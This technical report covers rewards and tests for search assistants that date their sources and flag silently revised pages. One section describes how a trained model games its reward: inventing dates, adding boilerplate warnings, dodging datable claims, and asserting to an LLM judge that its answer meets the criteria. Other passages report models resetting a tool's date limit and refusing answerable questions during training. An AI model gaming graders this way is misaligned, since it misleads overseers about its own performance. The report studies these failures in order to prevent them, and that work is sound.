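Flags make answers longer, so a model trained only on pairs where the flagged answer is better could learn to add a warning to everything. The four versions prevent this. The developer writes one answer with the flag "an archived copy gives 2.60 euros, and the page has no note about the change" and one without it. The flagged answer is better for the silently revised page and worse for the page with a notice, so length doesn't predict which answer is better.

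### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend on everything the model did before answering, so this method can also teach the model to request an archived copy. All three of the closest experiments used reinforcement learning.

#### CSEG: a reward for using sources well

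Zhao and colleagues built a test called Cross-Source Evidence Grounding, or CSEG, with six steps:

1. The main claim cites an existing and relevant page.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. The support comes from at least two independent origins.
4. The answer notices any conflict between the sources.
5. If the sources agree, the answer doesn't overstate them. If they conflict, it names which source supports which position.
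6. The answer settles a conflict by weighing the sources' authority, recency and consistency.

An answer's label is the number of the first step it fails, or 7 if it passes every step that applies. The researchers trained a reward model, CSEG-RM, to assign these labels. The 4-billion-parameter version labelled 83.9% of 1,160 test cases correctly.

They then used that model as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B, which wrote answers from fixed search results. An answer with label *y* received a reward of (*y* − 1)/6. After 200 training steps, the average label on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of answers labelled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

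Much of the improvement came from more answers citing properly. The number that failed the first step fell from 186 to 20. Among the answers that passed it, the average label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32, so the reward improved how the model handled its sources, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

The work also shows why rewarding correct answers isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from a Tencent search assistant that had all passed a correctness check, and 43.8% failed one of the first three steps, usually because several cited pages repeated the same original source.

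CSEG would need changes before it could teach a model about revised pages. Its sixth step favours recent sources and accepts each page's stated publication time, so it could reward a model for trusting a re-dated page. It also measures whether an answer fits its sources, not whether the answer is true, and the researchers recommend pairing it with a correctness check.

Constructing examples was worth the effort, however. Zhao and colleagues trained the same reward models either on constructed examples or on a model's ordinary answers to the same questions. With constructed examples, accuracy was 12.6 points higher for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.2 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter one. The ordinary answers rarely reached the later steps, so they provided few examples of those steps. Silent revisions with a usable snapshot are probably also rare in ordinary searches.

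#### LegalSearch-R1: learning to search by date

Courts generally have to apply the law in force at the time of the events. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article of Chinese criminal law whose 2009 and 2023 versions lead to opposite conclusions about probation. The researchers trained LegalSearch-R1, an assistant with 7 billion parameters, on 3,584 legal questions, of which 2,104 mentioned a particular year.

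The assistant could search the web, open pages, and search a local collection of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions. Each article had a start and an end date, and the search tool removed versions that were not in force at the time in question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, with no credit for putting a date in a search.

The assistant learned to include explicit dates in its searches. Over 112 training steps, the number of searches with an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250. In the final tests, it made 502 such searches on the kinds of task it had trained on and 537 on new kinds, while the other search assistants made between 97 and 227.

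Fan and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning, because all the assistants started from the same model with the same instructions. But the others were also trained on the legal questions, and none had both web search and dated statutes. LegalSearch-R1's training also gave extra weight to uncertain choices to speed up the learning of dated searches. The increase during training is therefore better evidence of reinforcement learning's effect than the comparison between assistants.

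The assistant averaged 55.9 across seven tasks, compared with 39.2 for the next-best search assistant. Its largest lead was in reciting the right version of an article, where it scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching text and no other system scored above 63.3. The local collection probably explains much of that lead.

An outcome reward could similarly teach an assistant to request the fare page as it stood in March, because the answer depends on that version. It is unlikely to teach the assistant to flag a silent revision, since an answer of 2.90 euros is correct with or without a flag. The legal task was also easier in that statutes have official start and end dates, while the transit page gives neither for its fare.

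#### EchoSpec: altered pages with known answers

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, come closest to the four-version design. They altered a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages in five ways and knew the correct response to each alteration:

- Adding reworded copies of the passage that supports the answer leaves the answer the same.
- Adding copies of a false claim leaves the answer the same.
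- Adding copies of a bare claim that happens to be true leaves the answer the same.
- Rewriting the supporting passage changes the answer to match the new text.
- Deleting the supporting passage means that the model should decline to answer.

The true and false copies had the same wording apart from the answer, so the model couldn't tell them apart by style. A rewritten passage resembles a silent revision, but the model never saw the old and new text together and didn't have to report the change.

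The model first learned from examples in which a larger model kept searching until it found the original passage. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, where it received 1 point for a correct answer backed by that passage or for rightly declining to answer, a quarter of a point for a correct answer without the passage, 0 for declining an answerable question, and −*λ* for a wrong answer.

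If the model has found the passage and its answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*λ*. Answering is better than declining when *p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which has the same form as the earlier threshold for flags. Yang and colleagues set *λ* at 0.1, so answering was better when the chance of being right was above about 9%.

Before training, eight copies of a false claim overturned 58.8% of the answers Qwen2.5-7B had originally got right. After training, they overturned 28.9%. Rewarding the same model only for correct answers instead raised the figure from 58.8% to 67.7%. Within 100 steps, that reward also reduced how often the model declined to answer questions whose supporting passage was missing, from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

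EchoSpec was less successful at teaching the model when to decline. The trained model declined 37.6% of questions when the passage was deleted, but also 27.8% when it was intact. With eight false copies present, it answered only 16.7% of all questions correctly, up from 5.5%. An assistant that flagged pages this indiscriminately would raise many false alarms.

### Replaying the web at a past date

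To practise on page histories, the assistant needs a search tool that can return web pages as they were on a chosen day. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines a date-controlled tool as one with an adjustable latest date. The researchers gave such tools to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and noticed that the models tended to reset the date, so they added an instruction forbidding it. A training system should make it impossible for the model to change the date.

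An ordinary search engine's date filter doesn't reliably exclude later information. El Lahib and colleagues found at least one page with major later information for 71% of their forecasting questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. When a model read such pages, its forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), compared with 0.242 when it read pages without later information. The leaks therefore made the model look far more skilled than it was.

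Forecasting researchers have responded by filtering the text itself. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, have a language model check every search result and remove anything that is dated after the cutoff or reveals the answer. This filter lowered five models' scores on 61 past questions by 25 to 37 points. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar check that ignores a result's age field, because the field may still show the original date after the page has changed.

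These filters would be a mistake here because they would remove the silently revised pages that the assistant has to learn from. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that removing a page also discards its earlier text, which a reader could have seen at the time, along with the later addition.

A store of dated snapshots avoids both problems. If the developer sets the date to 20 November 2026, the tool returns the latest copy of each page saved on or before that day. If the date is 20 April, it returns the copy of the fare page saved on 10 March. The log records when each copy was taken from the live web, so the correct retrieval date is the same whenever training takes place.

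The developer would have to download the snapshots first. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web assistants on old versions of websites, runs its own copies of the sites because the Wayback Machine limits how quickly programs can make requests and returns errors for pages it never saved. Replay also can't remove what the model remembers from training, so some examples should use invented operators and fares.

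### A reward with four parts

The reward for this behaviour could combine four scores:

*R* = 4*A* + *D* + 3*F* − *W*.

- *A* is 1 for a correct answer, 0 if the assistant declines or avoids the question, and −1 for a wrong answer.
- *D* is the share of the required retrieval dates that match the fetch log. If the log has no date, "unknown" is correct.
- *F* is 1 if the answer correctly flags a material mismatch between a page's date and its text.
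- *W* is 1 if the answer contains a false flag.

The weights 3 and 1 are illustrative. They are the benefit and harm that the previous section assumed for a typical reader, so a flag is worthwhile when the chance of a mismatch is above 25%. If software adds the retrieval dates to the citations, *D* covers only the dates in the flag.

The table scores several answers to the question about the November fare.

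| Answer | Silently revised page | Page revised with notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.90, correct retrieval dates, flag about a missing note | 8 | 4 |
| 2.90, correct retrieval dates, no flag | 5 | 5 |
| 2.90, wrong retrieval dates, no flag | 4 | 4 |
| "Fares change, so ask the operator" | 0 | 0 |
| 2.60, correct retrieval dates, no flag | −3 | −3 |

#### How many pages should deserve a flag

Half of the versions in the four-page set should be flagged. A model that flagged every page would earn 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point per page from its flags, while a model that never flagged any would earn nothing. Perfect flagging would earn 1.5 points per page, so training would still reward improvement, but the model could first learn to flag every page. It would also learn to predict revisions far more often than they occur.

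Warning on every page loses points on average when fewer than a quarter of the pages need a flag. If the developer adds 16 ordinary pages to each set of four, the share that need one falls to 10%, and warning on every page loses an average of 0.6 points per page. Training could sensibly begin with the balanced set, so that the model has enough revisions to learn from, and then move to a more realistic mix.

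#### Keeping the cost of a false flag

GRPO, a common way of training on rewards, can cancel the chosen penalties. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Yang and colleagues show that the division removes the effect of *λ* in groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. With *λ* at 0.1, training with this division made the model decline 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

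False flags would have the same problem. Suppose two of eight answers contain a false flag and the answers are otherwise equally good. After the division, the two get −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, whether the penalty for a false flag is 1 point or 100. Correct flags are rescaled too, so a model that can't tell two kinds of page apart would learn to flag when the chance of a mismatch is above 50%, not 25%. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average without dividing.

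#### Rewarding the search for evidence

An assistant that never looks for archived snapshots will rarely find a revision, but it will also raise few false flags. The reward should therefore depend on how its flags compare with the archive's contents, not only with what the assistant fetched.

A small bonus for retrieving the snapshot could also help. EchoSpec gives the same bonus for finding the supporting passage whether the model then answers or declines, so the bonus doesn't affect that choice. It made no clear difference after training on the larger model's examples. When the model had learned from its own examples instead, the bonus reduced the share of answers that false copies overturned from 56.0% to 51.5%.

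*STAMP* (2026) assigns credit more precisely. It identifies which cited documents support the answer, then uses the log to credit the search or page request that first found each one. In the transit page example, the request for the March snapshot would get the credit for a correct flag.

### Ways to game the reward

A model can raise its score without becoming more useful. Each part of the proposed reward invites its own kind of cheating.

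If answers with dates score better, the model may invent plausible dates. A program should compare every date with the log, and a wrong date should score lower than "unknown". The training examples also need varied gaps between the retrieval date and the question date, or the model will learn that the question date is usually right.

A model could attach a boilerplate warning, such as "This page may have changed", to every answer. A flag should therefore count as correct only if it gives the claim that changed and the date of the earlier copy, which a program can check against the stored texts. A general warning should count as a false flag when the page needs no flag, and earn no credit when it does need one.

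**Avoiding datable claims.** An assistant can avoid mistakes by giving an answer with nothing to date, such as that fares vary. The proposed reward gives this answer 0, and gives 5 to a correct answer with correct dates. The developer also has to decide in advance which sources need a date. Otherwise an answer that dates only its easiest source would get full marks for *D*.

A penalty for wrong answers can still make the model too cautious, as the rise in refusals under GRPO shows. The developer should therefore track how often the assistant declines questions that its sources can answer.

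Training may require a language model to judge whether a sentence is a flag and what it claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how a trained model can exploit such a judge. Some answers asserted that they were correct or met the scoring criteria, and these scored 0.83 on average. The average fell to 0.42 when a judge instructed not to reward such assertions regraded them. At one point in training, all eight answers to the same question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the scores no longer showed which answer was best.

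The best protection is to give the judge little to decide. A program can check the fare, the dates and whether a note exists. The judge then only has to extract the claims from the flag and quote the words it relied on. A cheap model may be enough for that, since *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that less expensive judges can match the strongest ones on citation checks with well-specified criteria.

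Another defence is to change the criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method called Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. The paper's own method is meant to repair weak criteria before training begins. Neither method would help if the judge made the same mistake under every criterion.

Zhao and colleagues also have a useful way to detect gaming. In some of their examples, all the supporting pages repeat one original source, so no honest answer can get a label above 3. A higher label means that the judge made a mistake or the model learned to present copies as independent support. An equivalent test for revision flags uses a page with no earlier copy and no internal sign of a revision. The model cannot honestly say that such a page has changed, so any reward for that flag is a scoring error.

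### New tools and new kinds of source

The three experiments give limited evidence that such training carries over to new situations. EchoSpec worked about as well with two search systems that it had not used in training. Eight false copies overturned 29.4% of answers with one and 25.1% with the other, compared with 28.9% with the original system. But the pages still came from Wikipedia, and the false copies were of the same kind.

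LegalSearch-R1 scored 63.7 on six professional examinations outside its training tasks, while the next-best search assistant scored 53.9. Most of the questions stated a year, and LegalSearch-R1 had the same tools as before. CSEG's results come from one answer-writing model, which did not have to run its own searches, and mostly Chinese data from a single service.

Reporting a retrieval date may be harder to transfer to new tools, because tools record different times. A model that has learned to copy any timestamp it finds would report the wrong date when using a crawling service such as Firecrawl, which gives the time of its previous visit. Training should therefore include several tools whose date fields have different names and definitions, and some tools that return no date. Having the software supply the date, rather than the model, avoids most of this problem.

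A model trained only on Wikipedia might learn to treat the lack of an earlier copy as suspicious. The training set should therefore include sources with few or no snapshots, and many pages for which the right verdict is "cannot tell".

To find out whether the assistant has learned the general skill, the developer could leave one search tool and one kind of source, such as government datasets, out of training and test the assistant on those. Training on a wider range of tools and sources wouldn't show this by itself.

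## Grading the behaviour

Training needs a single reward, but a test can and should report several scores separately. An assistant may give the right fare with the wrong retrieval date, or catch every revision only because it flags every page.

### Six scores

| Score | Calculation | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all questions | Wrong facts |
| Retrieval-date match | Dates that agree with the fetch log ÷ dates required | Invented or miscopied dates |
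| Flag precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | Unfounded warnings |
| Flag recall | Correct flags ÷ all silently revised pages | Missed revisions |
| False alarm rate | Wrongly flagged pages ÷ all pages that need no flag | A habit of warning |
| Brier score | Average squared error of the assistant's probabilities | Misplaced confidence that a claim still holds |

As in the training reward, "unknown" counts as correct when the fetch log has no date, and a flag must identify the claim that changed. Testers should count missing and wrong dates separately, because a reader can see that a date is missing but not that it is wrong.

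An average over all questions can hide a serious failure. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on Chinese civil judgments from before and after the country adopted its Civil Code. The models chose the applicable law in over 70% of new-law cases but under 25% of old-law cases. If nine in ten test cases fell under the new law, a model scoring 70% on those and 25% on the rest would average 65.5%. A model scoring 65% on both would have almost the same average but be much more useful for questions about the old law.

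### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 pages, 40 of which were silently revised and should be flagged. The assistant flags 50 pages, 30 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently revised | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No flag needed | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

- Precision is 30/50, or 0.60.
- Recall is 30/40, or 0.75.
- The false alarm rate is 20/160, or 12.5%.

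The assistant made the right decision on 170 of the 200 pages (85%). An assistant that never flagged anything would score 80%, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes a fairly useful assistant from one that lacks the behaviour.

Different faults can also produce the same false alarm rate. Suppose 40 of the 160 pages carried a notice of their revisions, the rest were unchanged, and all 20 false alarms were on pages with a notice. The rate would then be 50% on those pages and zero on the unchanged ones. The assistant would be comparing texts well but overlooking notices, a specific fault that a developer can work on. If the 20 false alarms were on unchanged pages instead, the assistant would be reporting changes that never happened.

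Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. With only 40 revised pages, a 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 60% to 86%.

### When revisions are rare

Test designers include many revised pages because they need enough of them to measure recall. In ordinary use the share may be far lower, and precision falls with it. If *q* is the share of pages that are silently revised, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

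precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

The next table keeps the recall at 75% and the false alarm rate at 12.5%, and changes only the share of revised pages.

| Silently revised pages | Correct flags per 10,000 pages | False flags per 10,000 pages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 6% | 450 | 1,175 | 28% |
| 2% | 150 | 1,225 | 11% |

When 2% of pages have been silently revised, about eight of every nine flags are wrong, even though the assistant tells revised pages from unrevised ones exactly as well as it did in the test. With the earlier values for a typical reader, where a correct flag gains 3 points and a false one loses 1, the flags gain 3,500 points per 10,000 pages in the test and lose 775 in use. A developer who looked only at the share of flags that were correct in the test, 60%, would release a feature that does more harm than good.

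A precision figure means little without the share of test pages that were revised. Recall and the false alarm rate carry over better to real use, but only if the test pages resemble the real ones. If every revised page in the test has a usable snapshot and only half of those in real use do, recall could fall by about half.

To keep a precision of 60% when 2% of pages are revised, the assistant would need a false alarm rate of about 1%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 300 pages without a false alarm, because the upper 95% limit on the true rate after *n* such pages is roughly 3/*n*. Even a perfect result on 160 pages would leave a rate of 1.9% possible.

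### Scoring confidence

The Brier score covers the assistant's judgement of whether a claim still holds. For each claim *i*, the assistant gives a probability *p*ᵢ that the claim is true on the question date. The outcome *o*ᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. Over *N* claims,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. An assistant that gives the fare of 2.90 euros a 90% chance of being current scores 0.01 if the fare is current and 0.81 if it isn't, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty.

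Under this score, an assistant gains nothing on average by exaggerating its confidence or its doubt. If a claim has a probability *p* of being true and the assistant reports *x*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *x* = *p*.

Unlike expected calibration error, the Brier score also measures how well an assistant separates claims that are still true from those that aren't. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are still true. One assistant gives every claim an 80% chance of being true. Another gives a 95% chance to 80 claims, of which 76 are true, and a 20% chance to the other 20, of which 4 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.16, while the second, which can tell a reader which claims to recheck, has a better score of 0.07.

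Brier scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests have similar shares of true claims. If 98% of the claims were still true, an assistant that gave every claim a 98% chance would score 0.02 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Testers should therefore also report the score of that constant guess. They should collect the probabilities through a separate question, since an ordinary answer rarely needs a percentage.

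### What existing tests score

The test in *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing one in how it treats dates. It has 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Customs rules change often, and an old rate remains the right answer to a question about the period when it applied.

For written answers with one reference date, the test gives half a point for the right date and half for the right meaning, but an answer with the wrong date scores zero. This stops a model from getting credit for giving the right rule but the wrong year. However, an answer with no date also scores zero, so a correct answer can fail even when the question didn't ask for a date.

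One of the eight tasks puts a false statement about the rules before the question. The graders record whether the answer points out the conflict, but this doesn't affect the score. With no documents to check, models pointed it out 7% of the time. With the correct document, they pointed it out about 26% of the time and gave the correct value 66% of the time, so at least 40% of answers were correct but didn't mention the conflict. A test of revision flags would have to score whether the answer points out the conflict.

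Another task shows why grading should check the reason for a flag as well as the flag itself. The researchers altered one detail in some statements about the rules, then asked models whether each statement was accurate and what was wrong with it. With the source documents, GPT-5.2 rejected 95% of the altered statements but correctly explained the error in only 61%. In one statement, the researchers changed the share of passengers that customs officers could search from 5% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering from memory, rejected the statement but identified the date as the error.

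Sobhani and colleagues don't report false alarms for this task, but their percentages are consistent with 257 altered statements and 241 accurate ones. On those counts, GPT-5.2 would have wrongly rejected 86 of the accurate statements (36%) when it had the documents and 185 (77%) when it worked from memory. Its 92% detection rate from memory is less impressive because it would also have rejected most of the accurate statements.

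*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) addresses a different problem, that models may already remember the answers. The researchers' software collects recent news articles and has a language model write questions that require several of them. The researchers plan to replace the questions every quarter. The test questions in the first release concerned events from November and December 2025, and one researcher checked 200 of these questions by hand.

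Without internet access, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% on these 200 news questions and 72.2% on FreshQA, an older test of changeable facts. With search, its score on the news questions rose to 74.0%, so most of that score depends on what it found.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out questions whose answers may change and score only whether the final answer is right, so an assistant could get full marks without reporting a date or noticing a revision. They are working on an extension for changing answers. Their method of renewal would suit a test of whether assistants notice silent revisions, since a crawler could save a set of pages each quarter and compare them with the previous quarter's copies.

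### Reference answers that go out of date

A test compares each response with a reference answer, which can become outdated. SelfAware, a set of questions from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues checked five popular tests for such errors in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025). They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched for the current answers in July 2025. The tests' reference answers differed from the ones they found on 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, the least affected test, and on 64% in BoolQ.

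They also measured how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was out of date, which penalises the models with the most up-to-date knowledge. The rate was above 10% for most combinations of model and test, and the highest was 24%, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions.

These figures are an uncertain measure of ageing, because some of the disagreement probably came from the search or the matching rather than from changes in the world. When people checked a sample of the search results, the answer matched the evidence only about 90% of the time. The BoolQ figure also looks too high, since its questions have yes-or-no answers and random guesses would disagree with the references only about half the time.

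In the study of live search by Hu and colleagues, changes in the world or on the web caused 86% of the errors in the reference data. In 76% of the errors the answer had changed, and in another 10% the page chosen as evidence no longer supported the answer. The second kind is a problem even if the answer is still right, because a grader that opens the page today will mark a good citation as unsupported.

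Before counting a wrong answer against a model, the reviewers checked whether the reference answer was right for the time in question, then whether the grader had applied it properly. They recorded reference and grading errors separately from the model's own. But reviewing only failures misses outdated answers that were marked correct because they matched an outdated reference, so testers should also check the reference answers before the test.

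Reference answers go out of date mostly because the questions have no fixed date. The answer to "What does a ticket cost?" has to be replaced after every fare rise, but adding a date, as in "What did a ticket cost on 20 November 2026?", avoids this. In some of their instructions, Hu and colleagues told the model to take "current" to mean a particular year, and the end of that year if a precise time was needed. That is too coarse for a fare that changes in October. A test of revisions should specify the exact day each question refers to.

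### Frozen pages and the live web

A frozen test gives every assistant the same stored pages. The tester knows the history of each page, can repeat the test exactly, and can change one date while keeping everything else the same. Ahmed and colleagues keep a fixed version of their test for published results. They add new reversals to later versions and log the changes, so the collection can grow without invalidating old results.

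Unlike a frozen test, a live test can show whether a real fetch tool returns stale copies or omits their dates, but it measures the tool together with the model. On the same 144 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search and 41.0% with Tavily, an outside search service, which was lower than the 48.6% it scored without any search. A developer comparing two models through different search tools could easily mistake a difference between the tools for a difference between the models.

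Live results are also hard to reproduce. When another team repeats the test, the search engine may rank pages differently, and publishers may have revised some of them. Saving every page the assistant read at least lets others check the grading. Zhang and colleagues keep archived copies of their news articles for the same reason, but they obtained them from services such as archive.today, whose operator altered some stored pages. A tester should keep a separate copy of each page and a hash of its text.

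The frozen test is better for measuring flags, because whether a flag is correct depends on the page's history, and most live pages don't have a complete one. The live test is needed for retrieval dates, because a simulated tool with perfect timestamps would hide one of the main ways those dates go wrong.

### What code can check

As in training, code should check whatever it can and leave only the rest to a model judge, a language model that grades answers.

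| Question | Best checked by |
|---|---|
| Does each retrieval date match the log? | Code |
| Does the older date in a flag match the snapshot's capture date? | Code |
| Do the two fares in the flag appear in the two stored texts? | Code |
| Is a sentence a specific flag or a general warning? | A judge |
| Does the flag describe the change correctly? | A judge |
| Does the wording accuse the publisher of hiding something? | A judge |

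The first check needs a log, which outside testers may not have. Gemini's built-in search doesn't expose its results, according to Hu and colleagues, which is why they tested Gemini with OpenAI's search. Only the company that runs such a system can check whether a retrieval date is right.

Sobhani and colleagues split the grading between code and judges in a way that others could copy. Code extracts the dates from the reference answer. Three judges from different companies then answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response commits to a given date. The majority decides each question, and code calculates the score from those decisions. Because the judges never choose a number, a disputed grade can be traced to a particular decision.

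### How well judges agree with people

Researchers often report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Judge against final human labels on 200 responses | 92.5% correct |
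| Ahmed and colleagues | Two judges on 840 medical responses | *κ* = 0.93 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Two people on the same 200 responses | 76% agreement, *κ* = 0.62 |
| Sobhani and colleagues | Two experts' ratings of the judges' decisions | 94.2 points out of 100 |

The two judges agreed with each other much more closely than the two people did, though on a different set of responses. This doesn't show that the judges are more accurate, because they can both make the same mistakes. A third person settled 48 disagreements between the two people, which suggests that even choosing between "current", "superseded" and "unclear" is hard for some responses.

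The 94.2 points are the experts' rating of decisions that the judges had already made, and half of the points were for reasoning and clarity. The score is therefore not a percentage of matching verdicts, although the paper presents it as agreement.

Agreement between a judge and an expert varies with the kind of question and how the model found its answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compared a judge with a legal expert on 192 answers to questions about statutes at particular dates. The overall kappa was 0.75. Among the question types, it was lowest for questions about the law before an amendment (0.70). It was 0.59 to 0.64 when the models had answered from memory or through web search, which is the setting closest to a search assistant, and 0.73 to 0.81 when they had used a curated collection of laws.

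None of these studies measured how well judges recognise a revision flag. Even a small error rate could distort the results. Suppose an assistant wrongly flags 3 of 300 unchanged pages, and the judge mistakes ordinary wording for a flag in 5% of the other answers. The judge will report about 18 false alarms, a rate of 6% instead of 1%. A person should therefore read every flag that the judge reports on an unchanged page, along with a sample of the answers in which it found no flag.

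### Judges' own errors about dates

Judges can also be wrong about which document was valid when. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. For each, they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

- The wrong answer cites the old standard for a date after its replacement.
- The first correct answer cites the new standard for that date.
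- The second cites the old standard for a date before its replacement.
- The third cites a different old standard, which a newer document had updated but not replaced.

The correct answers expose judges that use shortcuts. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date. Its recall would have been excellent, but it wrongly flagged old standards that were still valid. The researchers also counted an error as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that another standard had replaced the cited one.

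The judges received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and in some runs they also received a record of which standards had been replaced. With a correct record they caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
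|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges could have found these errors themselves but mostly accepted the record. Changing its wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. After a warning that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors the record had caused it to miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that newer documents had updated but not replaced.

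Page change logs and web archives are often incomplete in the same way. If a tester tells the judge that the archive "found no revision", the judge may reject a correct flag, even when it has both texts. It is safer to give the judge the two dated texts and let code handle the log.

Similar texts may also mislead judges. When judges had only the documents, every false alarm about an updated standard involved two nearly identical titles. Shah and colleagues suspect that judges treat similarity as evidence that one document has replaced the other. Two copies of a fare page nearly always look alike, so a test of judges should include pairs with a new layout and the same fare. These results come from 48 standards and four judges, none among the newest models, so testers should repeat the check on the judge they plan to use.

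### A minimal test protocol

The protocol proposed below combines a frozen test, which produces most of the scores, with a small live test of retrieval dates.

1. Collect at least 100 silently revised pages, 100 with disclosed corrections, 100 re-dated pages and 300 unchanged ones. Include price lists, documentation and company policies as well as news. Some unchanged pages should have a new layout or mention a planned event, and some pages should have no earlier copy.
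2. Store each page with its capture date. Fix the question date to the day, and have a person check every reference answer against the stored texts.
3. Ask about the present and about an earlier date. Ask the same questions without any pages, to see how much the model already remembers.
4. Let code check the dates and figures. Use a judge only to interpret the flags, and measure its agreement with people on at least 200 answers, including many from revised pages.
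5. Report the six scores separately for each kind of page, with confidence intervals. Re-dated pages need their own flag, so keep them out of the figures for silent revision. Recalculate precision for several plausible shares of revised pages.
6. Run the date-swap check described below.
7. Run the live test on pages that the tester controls.

The date-swap check follows the experiment by Oh and colleagues, who offer it as a practical audit. The tester labels a page's old and new texts with two retrieval dates, the question date and the day after, then swaps the dates and changes nothing else. The tester repeats both arrangements with the texts in the opposite order, making four runs per page. Averaging over the order separates the effect of the dates from any preference for the first text.

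The tester should report both the change in accuracy and the share of pages on which the answer changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Some answers will vary by chance, so the tester should run one arrangement twice and use the difference as a baseline. The scoring should accept longer answers that contain the right fact, or it will count a change of phrasing as a change of answer.

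For the live test, the tester can publish some pages, wait for the assistant's tool to fetch them, and then change a price without changing the stated date. The site's server log shows when the tool next downloads each page. If the assistant reports today's date but the server received no request today, the tool returned a stored copy and the retrieval date is wrong. This check works even if the assistant doesn't expose its own logs, as long as the tester can recognise the tool's requests.
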